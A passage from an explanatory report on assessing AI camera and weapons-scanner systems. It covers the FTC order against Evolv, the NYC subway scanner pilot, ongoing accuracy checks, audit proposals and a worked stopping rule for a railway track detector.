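Evolv had also advertised a test by a sports security centre as fully independent. The FTC alleged that the company had helped design the test and remove negative findings from the report (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Evolv had earlier retracted a claim that the UK government had validated its product, according to 404 Media's *Shareholders Sue AI Weapon-Detecting Company*. A buyer who receives an "independent" report should ask who paid for it, who chose the test items and whether the supplier could edit the text.

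Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect on 5 December 2024. It permanently bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance.

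Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 also got 60 days to cancel. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or bought and installed more after using the first ones for 45 days. Presumably these schools had already had a chance to see how the scanners performed. A school that ran such a pilot without keeping careful records could have lost its right to cancel while learning very little about the scanners.

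The cancellation right covered about 237 scanners, roughly 4% of the total, and Evolv paid no penalty, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. Ferguson thought the cancellation right was only just within the FTC's powers, and another commissioner, Holyoak (2024), supported the case but opposed that right. Schools that want a way out of a contract therefore can't count on a regulator to provide one.

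### The New York subway pilot

While the FTC was investigating, New York police ran the subway trial of Evolv's scanners mentioned earlier, which lasted 30 days in the summer of 2024. They made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, found no guns and recorded 118 false positives (4.29% of scans), according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024) adds that the scanners found 12 knives, but police declined to say whether these were illegal weapons or tools that passengers may carry.

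At that rate, a station that scanned 20,000 passengers a day would get nearly 860 false alerts daily. The pilot averaged only about 92 scans a day across the whole network, so it barely tested whether the scanners could handle a crowd. The police statement also left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many passengers refused, although speed and staffing were two of Evolv's main selling points. When the results came out in October 2024, the police had not signed a contract with Evolv.

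Evolv has kept growing since the order. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that the company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, and Evolv says its scanners are in more than 1,500 school buildings and check about four million people a day. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that investors who said the company had misled them about its product, testing and accounts agreed to a $15 million settlement in April 2026, subject to court approval. A notice from Evolv says a court will consider a settlement of related shareholder suits on 21 October. None of this shows whether the scanners now work better, which a school can find out only by testing them.

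### Checks that continue after launch

Each month, someone should review a sample of footage that produced no alert. If reviewers watch 300 one-minute clips and find no missed event, the 3/n rule lets them conclude with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such clips contain one. But 100 cameras record 144,000 minutes a day, so the system could still miss events in up to 1,440 of those minutes.

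For rarer events, staff reports are more useful. If staff recorded 40 people on the track over a year and the system sent alerts for 30 of them, its recall was about 75%. This estimate is probably a little high, because the people staff notice may also be easier for the cameras to detect than those staff miss.

When the supplier updates the model, the deployer can run the old and new versions on the same live video for a week or two. Reviewers then check only the moments when the versions disagree, which takes much less time than repeating the whole shadow run. The tester should then stage events, in case both versions miss the same thing. If someone moves a camera, the tester should repeat the staged events in front of it, because recordings from the old position can't show what the system misses from the new one.

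A drift limit marks the point at which a change in the number of alerts is too large for staff to ignore. Suppose a system averaged 100 false alerts a month when the deployer approved it. If false alerts arrive independently, the monthly count will typically vary by about √100, or 10, in either direction. The count would exceed an upper limit of 130 by chance in about one month in 600. In practice, false alerts come in clusters, for example on a rainy night, so the deployer should use the variation it saw during shadow running to set a wider limit.

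There should also be a lower limit for false alerts, because a dirty lens or a disconnected camera could cause a fall to 60.

A public register lets outsiders follow the results. For each system, it should give the purpose, supplier, software version, number of alerts and their outcomes, known misses, latest test and contract end date. Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of the algorithms they use since 2020, though an entry that only describes a system doesn't show whether it works. New York's auditors asked the police to publish much of this information about ShotSpotter, but the police replied that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. The "87% false alarms" headline suggests their concern was reasonable, but publishing all three categories with clear definitions would prevent such mistakes better than withholding the figures. Results for individual cameras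 can stay confidential if they would show intruders where detection is weak.

### A proposal for spot audits

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for auditing city camera systems that can follow people from street to street. Before any AI output leaves the system, the operator declares which cameras and times the output covers and what it is for. An independent body called the Recorder, which can't see the footage or the output, checks the declaration against the rules and enters its decision in a tamper-resistant record.

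An operator could still lie, for example by claiming to look for a missing child while following a protester. Unannounced audits would compare some declarations with what the operator released. Fujii wants the expected penalty for misuse to exceed the benefit. If auditors check one release in 50 and always recognise a lie, the penalty must be more than 50 times the operator's gain.

Fujii accepts that the plan has gaps. An operator who bypasses the system leaves no record, the Recorder could come under the influence of the organisations it oversees, and the audits would enforce even discriminatory rules. No existing institution has taken on the Recorder's job.

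The audits would catch misuse but not inaccurate detection. A camera could wrongly report a gun every day, and the operator would still pass if it used each report for the declared purpose. An auditor with the right to arrive unannounced could also stage an event in front of a camera and check whether an alert appears, which would add little to the cost of the visit.

### A stopping rule for a track detector

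Before launch, while nobody yet has to defend the purchase, a deployer should write down what would make it withdraw the system. A railway that uses AI cameras to warn its control room about people on the track, for example, could have testers stage 60 intrusions every quarter without telling the operators when.

| Part of the rule | Too many missed intrusions | Too many false or irrelevant alerts |
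|---|---|---|
| Measure | Misses in the quarter's 60 staged intrusions | Average per day over two weeks |
| Threshold | Four or more | More than 40, the most that staff can check |
| Who decides | The head of operational safety, within one day | The control-room manager on duty, immediately |
| What happens | Alerts continue, but the railway no longer relies on them | The railway switches the alerts off |
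| What replaces it | Staff on the affected platforms, and trains enter at reduced speed | The same |

The threshold of four is a compromise. A detector that misses 1% of intrusions would reach it by chance in about one in 300 quarters, while one that misses 10% would reach it in about 86% of quarters. Lowering the threshold to three would catch the second detector in 95% of quarters, but the first would then fail by chance about once every 11 years. If the detector misses a real person, the head of operational safety should act at once instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

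The two columns lead to different actions. A detector that misses 10% of people still catches the other 90%, so switching it off would make the track less safe unless platform staff spotted more people than it does. Too many false alerts, however, take up time that staff need for their other work.

Neither the supplier nor the manager who bought the system should be able to waive the rule. The railway's safety board could allow an exception for up to 30 days if it publishes its reasons.

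A detector withdrawn for too many misses can return to service once the supplier has found and fixed the cause and the detector has missed at most two of 60 new staged intrusions. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, since a detector that misses only 1% of intrusions would fail the test nearly half the time. A detector withdrawn for too many false alerts also has to complete two weeks of shadow running with false alerts below the limit. A second withdrawal within a year ends the contract without a fee.

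Payments to the supplier should stop while the railway can't rely on the detector, and the savings can help pay for platform staff. The railway needs those staff available before launch, because a manager with nobody to send to the platforms will be reluctant to withdraw the detector, even when the rule requires it.
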